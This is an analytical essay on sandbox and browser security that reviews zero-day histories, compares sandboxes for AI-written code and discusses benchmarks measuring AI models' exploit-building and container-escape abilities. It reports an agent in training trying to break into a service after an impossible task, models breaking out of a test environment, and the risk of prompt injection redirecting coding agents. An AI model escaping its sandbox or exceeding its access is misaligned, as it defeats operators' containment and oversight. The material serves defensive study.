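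A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Google maintains that finding and fixing more bugs is not a sign of failure. That is right about the fixed bugs, since attackers can no longer use them once users have updated. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further, calling the defects "finite" and predicting that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

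Any one version of Firefox has a finite number of bugs, but developers keep changing the code. Google's automated checks stopped more than 20 new vulnerabilities from reaching Chrome's users in May alone. Reports of flaws in browsers' WebAssembly code stayed in single digits through 2023, then reached 37 in 2024, which *SoK* attributes to new features that developers had not tested enough. Holley's prediction could come true only if people found old bugs faster than developers added new ones. The best sign of that would be fewer bugs found in searches at least as thorough as earlier ones.

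### Estimating what remains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If many fish in the second sample are marked, the lake probably holds few others. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the simplest version of this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

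Suppose that one team finds *n₁* bugs in a browser, a second team finds *n₂*, and *m* bugs are on both lists. If the second team is equally likely to find every bug, it should find the same share of the first team's bugs as of all *N* bugs in the browser. So *m*/*n₁* ≈ *n₂*/*N*, which gives

*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

If one team finds 40 bugs and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, the second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. Its own 30 bugs should then be about 30% of the total, *N*, so *N* ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different bugs, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

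But some bugs are much easier to find than others. Suppose the browser really has 250 bugs, of which 50 are easy to find and 200 are hard. The first team finds 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 30 + 10 = 40 bugs. The second finds 40% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 20 + 10 = 30 bugs. Even if the teams work independently, they should have about 50 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12 easy bugs in common, but only 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 hard ones.

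The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 12.5 = 96 bugs, but there are 250. The estimate is too low because the teams keep finding the same easy bugs, which makes it look as though they have covered most of the browser. About 192 bugs remain, not the 38 that the estimate implies, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

Browser records suggest that bugs do differ in this way. Atefi and colleagues studied about 25,000 Chromium and 6,000 Firefox reports and found that a second person was most likely to rediscover a bug within days of the first report. After that, the chance dropped quickly and stayed low for a long time. They concluded that a limited pool of bugs is easy to find, while others may stay hidden for long periods. Chrome's 13-year-old escape was evidently one of the bugs that are hard to find.

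Some statistical models allow for differences among both bugs and the people looking for them. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses one. In its worked example, six samples contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the model predicts a total of 24. Such a model still infers the number of hard-to-find bugs from the few that people have found, so it provides little information about a kind of bug that no current method detects.

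Other problems push the estimate up. Atefi and colleagues found that companies' own staff and outside bounty hunters tend to report different types of bugs. If two groups search different parts of a browser, they will find few of the same bugs, even if few remain. Quick repairs also reduce the overlap, because nobody can rediscover a bug that has been fixed. Google took an average of 81 days to fix a flaw in a stable release of Chromium, and 8.6% of those flaws had a second report. Flaws in development releases were fixed in an average of 12 days, which gave outsiders far less time to rediscover them, and 4.3% had a second report.

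Even counting the overlap can be difficult. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that two crashes found by fuzzing may or may not have the same cause, and that fuzzing results are not independent samples. It concludes that the method does not work for vulnerabilities found this way.

AI tools may worsen the bias towards easy bugs. Mozilla received more duplicate reports before it changed its rules in March, and some researchers were reporting bugs just before its internal tools found them. It now gives those tools seven days to find a new bug before an outsider can claim a reward for it. Under the formula, the extra duplicates would imply that few bugs remain. But if many people are running similar models on the same code, they may only be finding the bugs that those models find easily.

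## Vulnerability histories and attacks on deployed systems

Attackers use far fewer flaws than people choose to report through bug bounties, and the flaws they use show which boundaries the attackers considered worth breaking.

Google's threat intelligence team publishes a yearly count of zero-days it knows attackers have used. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 across all kinds of software in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 in 2023. Less than 10% of the 2025 total, at most eight, were in browsers. Google counted 17 browser zero-days in 2023 and 11 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*. Seven of those 11 were in Chrome, three in Safari and one in Firefox (The Hacker News, 2025).

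The yearly number of exploited zero-days in Chrome has barely changed. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports eight by 10 November 2026, and IBTimes Australia also gives eight for 2025, though that figure may include flaws that researchers had only demonstrated, according to The Hacker News. The number of security bugs that Google fixed in each version of Chrome rose more than tenfold over the same period. An attacker needs only one working exploit at a time, so more known bugs need not lead to more attacks. Google may also have fixed many of the bugs before attackers could use them.

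### One flaw or a chain

According to their official descriptions, at least four of the eight Chrome flaws in 2026 gave attackers control only inside the sandbox. One was CVE-2026-11645, which Poireault (2026) reported in June in *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. Another was a type confusion in V8 that Google patched in September. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) quotes the flaw's finder, Salvatore Gulizia, as describing control of the JavaScript heap, which the V8 heap sandbox is meant to contain. An attacker who wanted the user's files might therefore have had to escape both the V8 heap sandbox and Chrome's own sandbox.

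Charrier and colleagues describe five flaws from 2025 that let attackers escape a browser's sandbox. One depended on Windows and one on Android's system for running apps, while the other three involved graphics software for Qualcomm, Mali or Apple hardware. None was a general weakness in the sandbox itself. An exploit for one flaw would not normally work on a device with a different operating system or graphics chip, so an attacker with varied targets would need several exploits.

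Google's team saw attackers use two of the graphics flaws on Android, each in a chain of three vulnerabilities. The attackers needed another vulnerability to cross each boundary. The first let them take over the renderer, the second gave them access to Chrome's graphics process, and the third was in the kernel or one of its drivers.

By contrast, the same review describes a service on some Samsung phones that scanned the owner's pictures using an image-reading library with no sandbox. Attackers needed only one memory corruption flaw in that library to reach every photo and video on the phone. They did not have to take over the rest of the phone, because the vulnerable process already had access to those files.

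It is less clear how often browser attacks need a chain. In 2024, about 90% of the chains that combined several zero-days targeted mobile devices, but that figure leaves out attacks without such a chain. Chains also distort the yearly zero-day counts, because a single attack can add to both the browser and operating-system totals. Operating-system zero-days rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise on phones to longer chains.

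### Operation ForumTroll

The Windows escape is the best documented of the five. In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections that began with emailed invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum for scientists and other experts. The emails went to media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks in Russia. Clicking the link in the email was enough to let the attackers take over a recipient's computer if it opened in Chrome.

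The flaw, CVE-2025-2783, was a logic error in how Chrome's processes exchange messages on Windows. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traces it to an obscure Windows quirk. Chrome's programmers had guarded against one form of the quirk but overlooked another. The mistake let a compromised renderer run code in the unsandboxed browser process without doing anything obviously forbidden, so the restrictions Windows places on renderers did not help.

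The attackers installed spyware that could record keystrokes, run commands and collect Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Firefox's developers soon found a similar mistake in their own code and released a fix.

Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that took over the renderer. To capture it, the company would have had to wait for another wave of attacks while users remained at risk. But Google's patch for the sandbox escape, released on 25 March, broke the whole chain. Layers also help defenders this way, because an attack that needs two flaws stops working when either one is fixed.

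Kaspersky at first blamed a state-sponsored group. It later concluded that the attackers had used tools from Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly known as Hacking Team. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Governments may therefore be able to buy sandbox escapes that they cannot find themselves.

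### What detection misses

Kaspersky's software happened to catch most stages of this attack. Each link was personalized and worked only briefly, and when Kaspersky's analysts visited the site, it redirected them to the real forum. They traced the spyware's use back to 2022, about three years before they identified it. Dante, a more advanced Memento Labs product that the same group used in other attacks, deletes itself if it receives no commands for a set number of days.

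Google's yearly figures include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, and Google revises them as it learns of older cases. It first reported 75 zero-days for 2024 and now counts 78. Charrier and colleagues read the fall in browser zero-days as a sign that stronger defences are working, but they also believe that attackers have become better at hiding. Since either would lower the count, it is impossible to tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

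The count can also rise because investigators find more of the flaws used in each attack. In 2025 they recovered more complete chains than in the past, when they sometimes found only one flaw from an attack. The flaws they missed may have gone unpatched for longer, and attackers could have reused them.

### Five sandboxes for AI-written code

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products in which companies run AI-written code. They tested all five on one Linux server with default settings and read public records up to May 2026. Three of the products use microVMs: e2b (built on Firecracker), Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) and microsandbox (libkrun). The fourth is gVisor, a user-space kernel. The fifth, Daytona, uses a program called runc to set up ordinary containers.

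Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that an operator runs hostile code on their own machine. They left out attacks by one customer on another, hardware side channels, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live exploitation of unpublished flaws. They did not test known exploits, so their results describe how exposed each product is, not how often an attack on it succeeds. They deliberately did not rank the products overall.

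| Product and engine | System calls the filter allows | Host details leaked, out of 28 probes | Engine vulnerabilities in 24 months | Classed as escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b (Firecracker) | 55 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | No filter | 0 | 0 | – |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, number unknown | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| gVisor | 84 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc) | No filter | 10 | 4 | 4 |

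The filter applies to the host process that runs the sandbox. Daytona has no filter because it starts every container in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter. Daytona's result therefore reflects its developers' choice and does not apply to all containers. Customers cannot easily reverse that choice. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered seven standard Linux protections, and customers cannot add five of them to Daytona without changing its source code. The same is true of one protection for gVisor and none for the three microVM products.

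They also tested whether a confined program could reach 14 kernel features and files linked to past attacks. It could reach five in gVisor, seven in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and in Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. These counts are hard to compare across designs because a program that reaches one of these features in Daytona is using the host's kernel, while in a microVM such as Arrakis it is usually using the guest's. Arrakis's higher count therefore does not mean it is weaker than Daytona.

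### What the sandboxes reveal about their host

Each of the 28 probes looked for a detail of the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. Such a leak can help an attacker prepare an escape, though it is not itself an escape. For instance, an attacker can use the kernel version and microcode revision to guess which known flaws the operator has not yet patched, and a disk serial number to recognise the same machine later.

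gVisor revealed the host's total memory and its hardware product name, because the Sentry had not replaced the files that contain them. Arrakis revealed the processor's model name, although an operator can hide it with a setting. Daytona revealed all three of these details and seven others, mostly because its containers share the host's kernel. One of the ten appeared only in some runs, depending on which disks earlier sandboxes had left attached.

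The causes of the leaks therefore matter more than the difference between one leak and two. A developer can fix a missing file or a poor default, but a container will always run on the host's kernel.

### Two years of published vulnerabilities

All four runc vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026 could let a program escape its container, although one allowed only a limited escape. Three appeared on the same day in November 2025 and involved errors in how runc prepares a container's view of the file system. At least three older runc flaws involved the same kind of error. In total, 13 of runc's 16 published vulnerabilities have allowed escapes.

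None of the three gVisor vulnerabilities allowed an escape. Two revealed information about the host, and one affected only the inside of the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found only one escape in gVisor's history, from 2018.

The two Firecracker vulnerabilities date from 2026. One is an out-of-bounds write in a virtual device, which might let a guest take over the Firecracker process. The other is in the program that sets up Firecracker's restrictions on the host, and could let an attacker overwrite host files. Nobody has published a complete takeover of the host using either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call them Firecracker's first published escape-class flaws, although they also list a potential escape that predates 2021. Firecracker has the shortest list of allowed system calls of any product they measured, but filtering system calls does not remove bugs from Firecracker's own code.

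The first Cloud Hypervisor flaw that could lead to an escape followed in May 2026. It was a use-after-free in the virtual disk, and according to the official advisory, an attacker could develop it into a full escape. Cloud Hypervisor's other flaw could expose data from the host.

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years, compared with 11 for the five engines together. Most of the kernel's flaws are not known to allow an escape, and many are in code that a container cannot reach. But containers are exposed to more of them than microVMs or gVisor are, so counting only runc's four vulnerabilities leaves out flaws in most of the code a container depends on.

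### Why libkrun's zero does not mean safe

Libkrun may have no published vulnerabilities because it has no serious flaws, because nobody has looked hard enough, or because its developers fixed flaws without announcing them.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider the second explanation the most likely. They found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security, so they left it out of their ranking by vulnerabilities and called its risk unmeasured. It also has no system-call filter to limit the damage if someone finds a flaw.

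Even if libkrun had received as much scrutiny as Firecracker, a two-year count of zero published vulnerabilities would not be surprising. Libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code and Firecracker about 85,000. At Firecracker's rate of published vulnerabilities per line, libkrun would average 2 × 72/85 ≈ 1.7 in two years. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of none would be e^(−1.7), or about 18%.

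Adjusting for size can also reverse a comparison. Runc has about 310,000 lines, so its four vulnerabilities amount to 1.3 per 100,000 lines, while Firecracker's two amount to 2.4. The lower rate does not make runc safer, because a line that handles hostile input matters more than one that prints a help message. Age also affects the counts. Runc is almost 11 years old and libkrun less than six, so runc's developers have had more time to introduce mistakes, and people have had more time to find them.

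The scrutiny each project receives is harder to measure. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 34,200 users have starred Firecracker, 13,200 runc and 2,100 libkrun, but users can star a project that interests them without reviewing its security. Google fuzzes gVisor continuously and publishes the results. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automatic checks compile the programs without running them. One of the 18 covers the virtual disk, where a member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, eventually found the use-after-free by hand. Firecracker has no public fuzzer, though Amazon may well run one privately.

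Thorough testing can raise or lower a vulnerability count. If gVisor's fuzzer finds a bug and Google quietly fixes it, the bug may never get a CVE number.

The numbers are also very small. If each escape were equally likely to occur in runc or gVisor, all four would be in runc with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. But three of the four were related flaws published together, and counting those as one discovery raises the probability to 25%. Stronger evidence that gVisor confines code better than runc comes from gVisor's design and runc's longer record of escapes.

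### From a fix to a protected user

The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a fix on the day they disclosed each flaw. Runc's developers did so for 15 of 16 flaws and took 26 days for the other. Maintainers commonly keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, so the time from disclosure to fix doesn't show how long they had already known about the flaw.

gVisor's developers work in the opposite order. They released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received public CVE entries. Users who installed every release had protection early, but those who stayed on an older version had no public warning that they needed to update.

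The longer delays came from the products built on these engines. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while the engine's developers published 12 releases. The 471 days are the age of the version, not how long users were exposed to a known flaw. By 21 May 2026, Arrakis had gone at least 90 days without the fix for the data exposure and at least seven days without the fix for the potential escape.

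The self-hosted version of e2b had kept the same Firecracker build for 399 days and had lacked the fix for the out-of-bounds write for at least 44 days. The company's cloud service may use a newer build, but outsiders cannot check.

Daytona's default installation gets runc from Docker, which included every runc fix from the two-year period. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu's standard package archive would have lacked the fixes for the three flaws of November 2025. Ubuntu decided not to add them to the package for its 2024 release because it considered the changes too intrusive.

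Chrome users also face delays. At the start of August, researchers reported two of the V8 flaws that attackers exploited in 2026, and Google patched them 30 and 33 days later. Google has not disclosed when the attacks began. Help Net Security reports that Google had rated one of them only Medium severity and paid $2,500 for it. Google patched November's XML flaw within three days of the report, but an update takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome. The US government gave its agencies until 24 November, 15 days after the patch, to install it.

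An update policy can therefore matter as much as the type of sandbox. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products, Daytona had the weakest boundary but all the published fixes for its engine, while Arrakis and self-hosted e2b had stronger boundaries with publicly known vulnerabilities.

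## Experiments that switch defences on and off

Experiments can isolate the effect of a sandbox's design by keeping the vulnerability the same and changing only the defence. This effect is impossible to isolate from published vulnerabilities, which also depend on the sandbox's age and the scrutiny it has received.

Human attackers are poorly suited to these experiments. Someone who has exploited a flaw with a defence off will remember how they did it when they try again with the defence on, and few experts would repeat the exercise for hundreds of flaws. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, and researchers can keep its instructions and time limit the same when they change the defence.

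### How ExploitGym works

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, used AI agents in this way on 898 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 were in ordinary user programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to develop an exploit that runs code with rights an attacker should not have. It proves success by retrieving a secret text that only such code can read. Because the agent is told about the flaw, the test measures skill at exploiting flaws, not at finding them.

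A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers checked 58 attempts by hand. One judging agent agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

This check matters because the agents often exploited a flaw other than the intended one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used a different flaw in 69 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 but used a different flaw in 90. Those attempts were excluded from the official scores to keep the vulnerability the same. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked, so the scores understate what the agents could do to this software.

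The researchers can switch two defences on or off for each kind of target. For user programs, these are address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts code and data at unpredictable addresses, and stack canaries, secret values that reveal when a program has overwritten part of its stack. For V8, they are ASLR and the V8 heap sandbox. For the kernel, they are address randomisation and a setting that stops ordinary programs from creating user namespaces, which would let them reach more of the kernel's code.

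### Results with and without defences

With all these defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and four other models exploited between 4 and 15 each. Wang and colleagues then reran every successful task with the defences on.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | Share left | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on | Share left |
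|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User programs | 107 | 25 | 23% | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 45% | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 25% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 29% | 120 | 21 | 18% |

The defences stopped most of the attacks. GPT-5.4's successes fell from 54 to three, and the four weakest models, which had exploited 38 flaws between them, failed every time. In one task, with the defences on, GPT-5.4 could no longer build a complete exploit from a V8 flaw that had at first seemed to cause only a harmless error in the normal version of the program.

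But a defence that stops one attacker may be much less effective against another. The same two V8 defences stopped 89% of GPT-5.5's attacks (95% confidence interval about 72–96%) but only 55% of Mythos Preview's (about 40–70%). The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain that gap because the intervals don't overlap. For the kernel, the difference between the two models may be due to chance, because Mythos Preview's result rests on 12 flaws and the interval for the share stopped is 47–91%.

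The results also allow a rough estimate of how much the defences add to an attacker's costs. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $260 for each of its 120 successes. If attempts cost the same with the defences on, and the tasks it had already failed stayed unsolved, each of the 21 remaining successes would cost nearly $1,500. That is almost six times as much, but still cheap compared with what people pay for working exploits.

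Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the AI companies' safety filters, which are separate from the target, turned off. When the team turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. But the agents made no special effort to get around the filters, and an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers can leave such filters out.

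### What the drop can't explain

The V8 result does not show how well the V8 heap sandbox works by itself, because the researchers switched it on together with ASLR. Perhaps ASLR alone would have let 60% of the attacks succeed and the sandbox alone 75%, which would leave 45% with both on if the two act independently. Or the sandbox may account for the whole reduction. Telling these apart requires runs with neither defence, with each one alone and with both. ExploitGym has a separate switch for each defence, so another team could do the missing runs with each one alone.

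Some of the V8 flaws were weaknesses in the V8 heap sandbox itself, including ones that Bars and colleagues had found with their tool SbxBrk. Turning the sandbox on would probably not stop exploits for these flaws, so the 45% partly depends on how many of them the researchers collected.

Another problem is that the team reran only the tasks an agent had already solved. Suppose Mythos Preview has a 70% chance of solving each of these tasks on any attempt with the defences off. If it repeated its 38 successful V8 tasks with nothing changed, it would solve about 27 of them. The 17 it solved with the defences on would then be 63% of what it would have solved without them, rather than 45%. Rerunning the tasks with the defences still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

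The experiment also has an error that makes the defences look stronger than they are. Agents that failed a task with the defences off never got to try it again with them on, though they might have solved it on that second attempt. The time limit may have had the same effect, since getting around the defences takes extra work. With the defences off and six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

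Wang and colleagues tested V8 outside a browser, so the biggest omission is Chrome's renderer sandbox. In Chrome, an attacker who succeeded at one of these tasks would control only a renderer process. The 17 successes are therefore evidence about a defence inside that sandbox, and don't show that Mythos Preview could have reached a user's files.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser during expert-led tests and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Opening a file in the browser was enough to trigger the attack. This is strong evidence that an AI model can build such an attack, but the report gives no success rate to compare with ExploitGym's figures.

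### Later scores

Models have improved considerably on ExploitGym since May, when Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, scored 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra itself, 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

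Small differences between these scores mean little because the test conditions varied. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 33.7% with six, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. OpenAI reported 30.3% in tests with no six-hour limit, so the same model did slightly worse with more time. ITmedia gave its figures in a report on a July incident in which models taking ExploitGym broke out of OpenAI's test environment.

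The test has also changed. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.1 describes a version with 869 tasks, in which the model being tested also judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. A model that judged itself leniently would get a higher score. Both companies also published overall scores without comparing results with the defences on and off. The scores show that the attackers are getting better, but the May results remain the best evidence of how much these defences help.

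A related test, ExploitBench, keeps the V8 heap sandbox on throughout and records how far each attempt gets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview got past the sandbox for more than half of 41 known V8 flaws and gained full control of V8's process for 21 (51%). This is close to ExploitGym's 45%, but the two tests are not equivalent. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw and several attempts, and its 51% is a share of all 41 flaws, whereas ExploitGym's 45% is a share of only those the model had already exploited without the sandbox.

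OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. It was concerned that models might have learned about the benchmark's older flaws in training, so it assembled a set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with more room to work. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much GPT-6 Astra had remembered. It does suggest that a perfect score on old flaws is a poor guide to how a model will do on new ones.

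### Containers with known weaknesses

ExploitGym's kernel tasks start inside a restricted environment, but most of its tasks have no sandbox around the target. Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly tested container escapes with SandboxEscapeBench. They planted a known weakness in each of 18 container set-ups and rated the difficulty of each escape from one to five. The weaknesses ranged from simple configuration mistakes to kernel flaws. Each model got five attempts at each task.

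None of the first models tested solved any task on the two hardest levels, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. The best of these models succeeded in 40% of attempts on the middle level. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, later solved every task at least once. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the first models, so the higher limit may explain some of the improvement.

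Marchand and colleagues also ran some tasks in which they told the model what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but it made little difference to GPT-5 when the budget was large enough. Keeping the details of a container's configuration secret may therefore slow some attackers but not others.

Every set-up in SandboxEscapeBench contained a weakness that the researchers knew would allow an escape, and there was no matching set-up with the weakness removed. The results show that a capable model will probably find and use a known weakness, so a container with one offers little protection. The benchmark does not test whether a model can escape from a patched, well-configured container.

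Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, set models challenges using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of each group. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The challenges cover many kinds of system, so these percentages are not escape rates for containers or any other sandbox.

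### Multiplying two layers

Chrome runs the V8 heap sandbox inside the renderer's sandbox. Multiplying the chances of getting through each layer gives the chance of getting through both only if the layers fail independently. Mythos Preview could still exploit 45% of its V8 flaws with the inner defences on. If it could also get past the renderer's sandbox in 20% of cases, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the layers failed independently, an attack would get through both in 9% of cases (0.45 × 0.20).

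The formula that holds in every case is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The simple multiplication uses 0.20 for the last term, which is right only if getting through the first layer doesn't change the chance of getting through the second. Without that assumption, the same two rates allow the share of attacks that defeat both layers to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. It is 20% if every attack that defeats the second layer also defeats the first, and 0 if no attack can defeat both.

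Differences in skill are one reason to expect more than 9% of attempts to get through both layers. Suppose that half of all attackers are experts, who get through the first layer 80% of the time and the second 36% of the time. The other half are beginners, whose rates are 10% and 4%. The averages are still 45% and 20%, but experts get through both layers in 0.80 × 0.36 = 28.8% of attempts and beginners in 0.4%, which averages 14.6%. Even though the layers are independent for each attacker, the overall rate is more than 50% higher than the 9% obtained by multiplying the averages. The large gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on V8 suggests that differences in skill of this size are realistic.

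Two layers can share a weakness, such as a flaw in the kernel or processor that both depend on. Several layers may also rely on the same secret, such as where something is in memory, so one flaw that lets an attacker read memory may weaken them all.

Sometimes the dependence helps the defender. An attacker who has taken over a renderer can reach far less of the kernel than someone with an ordinary account on the computer. If researchers measured the 20% by attacking from an ordinary account, the true figure for an attacker starting in the renderer would be lower. Researchers therefore have to measure the second layer's failure rate using attackers who start with only the access they would gain by breaking the first layer.

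Testing the two combinations missing from ExploitGym, ASLR alone and the V8 heap sandbox alone, would directly show whether the defences fail independently. If they do, multiplying the share of attacks that succeed against ASLR alone by the share that succeed against the sandbox alone should give a figure close to the 45% that Mythos Preview achieved against both. A much smaller product would mean that the two defences tend to fail together.

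### Repeated attempts

The 45% from ExploitGym is a share of flaws, not a chance of success per attempt. If Mythos Preview could always exploit 17 of the 38 flaws and never the other 21, repeated attempts would not help it exploit any more of them. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 9% chance of success on each would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Real results seem to lie between these extremes. On SRE-Bench, which tests how well models can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, four would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%. Instead, the model failed all four attempts on most of the tasks it failed in a single attempt. The result shows that the formula for independent attempts can greatly overestimate the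 benefit of repetition, although SRE-Bench does not test exploits.

An attacker can gain more by switching models than by repeating an attempt with the same one. In the original ExploitGym runs, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with 91 in common. Together they solved 186, and the other models solved four more, for a total of 190. Including the six-hour runs raises the total to 239. An attacker can also switch to a different flaw, which is easier now that AI tools find large numbers of bugs.

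Newer models may need fewer attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Two layers take more attempts to break if each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. An attacker who gets through the first layer on 45% of attempts and the second on 20% needs about 11 attempts on average (1/0.09) if they must get through both in one go. If they can stay inside the first layer while they work on the second, they need about seven, of which 2.2 are at the first layer and five at the second. The difference is much larger for stronger layers. If each layer stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker needs an average of 10,000 attempts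 when every failure sends them back, but only 200 when they can keep their place.

A defender can therefore gain a lot by ending the attack after a failure. Chrome's browser process does this when it shuts down a renderer that has requested another site's data. Sometimes a failed attack ends itself by accident. In SandboxEscapeBench, all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs left the sandbox unresponsive, so the model could do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues counted these runs as failures, partly because a crash in a real system would attract attention. But if the system restarts and nobody investigates, the attacker can try again.

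## Isolating AI models that run code

A program in an advertisement must exploit a bug in the browser's renderer code before it can run machine code in the renderer process. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and tests software, doesn't face this first obstacle because its job includes running commands. Containing it therefore depends entirely on the sandbox's outer boundary.

A harmless agent may become harmful after reading web pages, bug reports or other people's code, any of which may contain the indirect prompt injection that NVIDIA's team warned about. The operator has to plan for an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, just as Chrome's developers plan for a compromised renderer.

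Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files, in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI unintentionally made the task impossible, according to its technical report on a later incident. The agent kept looking for a solution long after a person would probably have given up and asked for the files, and eventually tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed.

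Programming also requires more access outside the sandbox than displaying a web page does. A renderer can do most of its work by exchanging messages with a few other browser processes, but a coding agent often has to download software packages and use credentials such as passwords and access keys. Each gives confined code something to attack or misuse.

### Laptops, hosted interpreters and test environments

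A developer's laptop holds their email, saved passwords and tax returns alongside their project. An agent running as an ordinary program under the developer's account can usually read all of these, because the operating system treats its requests as the developer's own. A sandbox therefore has to separate the agent's commands from the rest of the account, for instance by giving them access only to the project's folder. Marchand and colleagues noted that many local tools use Docker containers for this.

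OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode for commands that need access the sandbox denies. OpenAI says a second model reviews each one and either blocks it or asks the user. This saves the developer from approving everything by hand, but the boundary then depends partly on the second model's judgement.

A hosted code interpreter runs a chatbot's programs on the provider's servers, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet the user has uploaded. The code can't reach the user's laptop, but the server may also hold other customers' data. The provider therefore has the same problem as a cloud company running a stranger's program, and the largest providers typically use microVMs or user-space kernels. Neither protects the spreadsheet, which has to be inside the sandbox. If the code can contact any address, it can send the spreadsheet to anyone.

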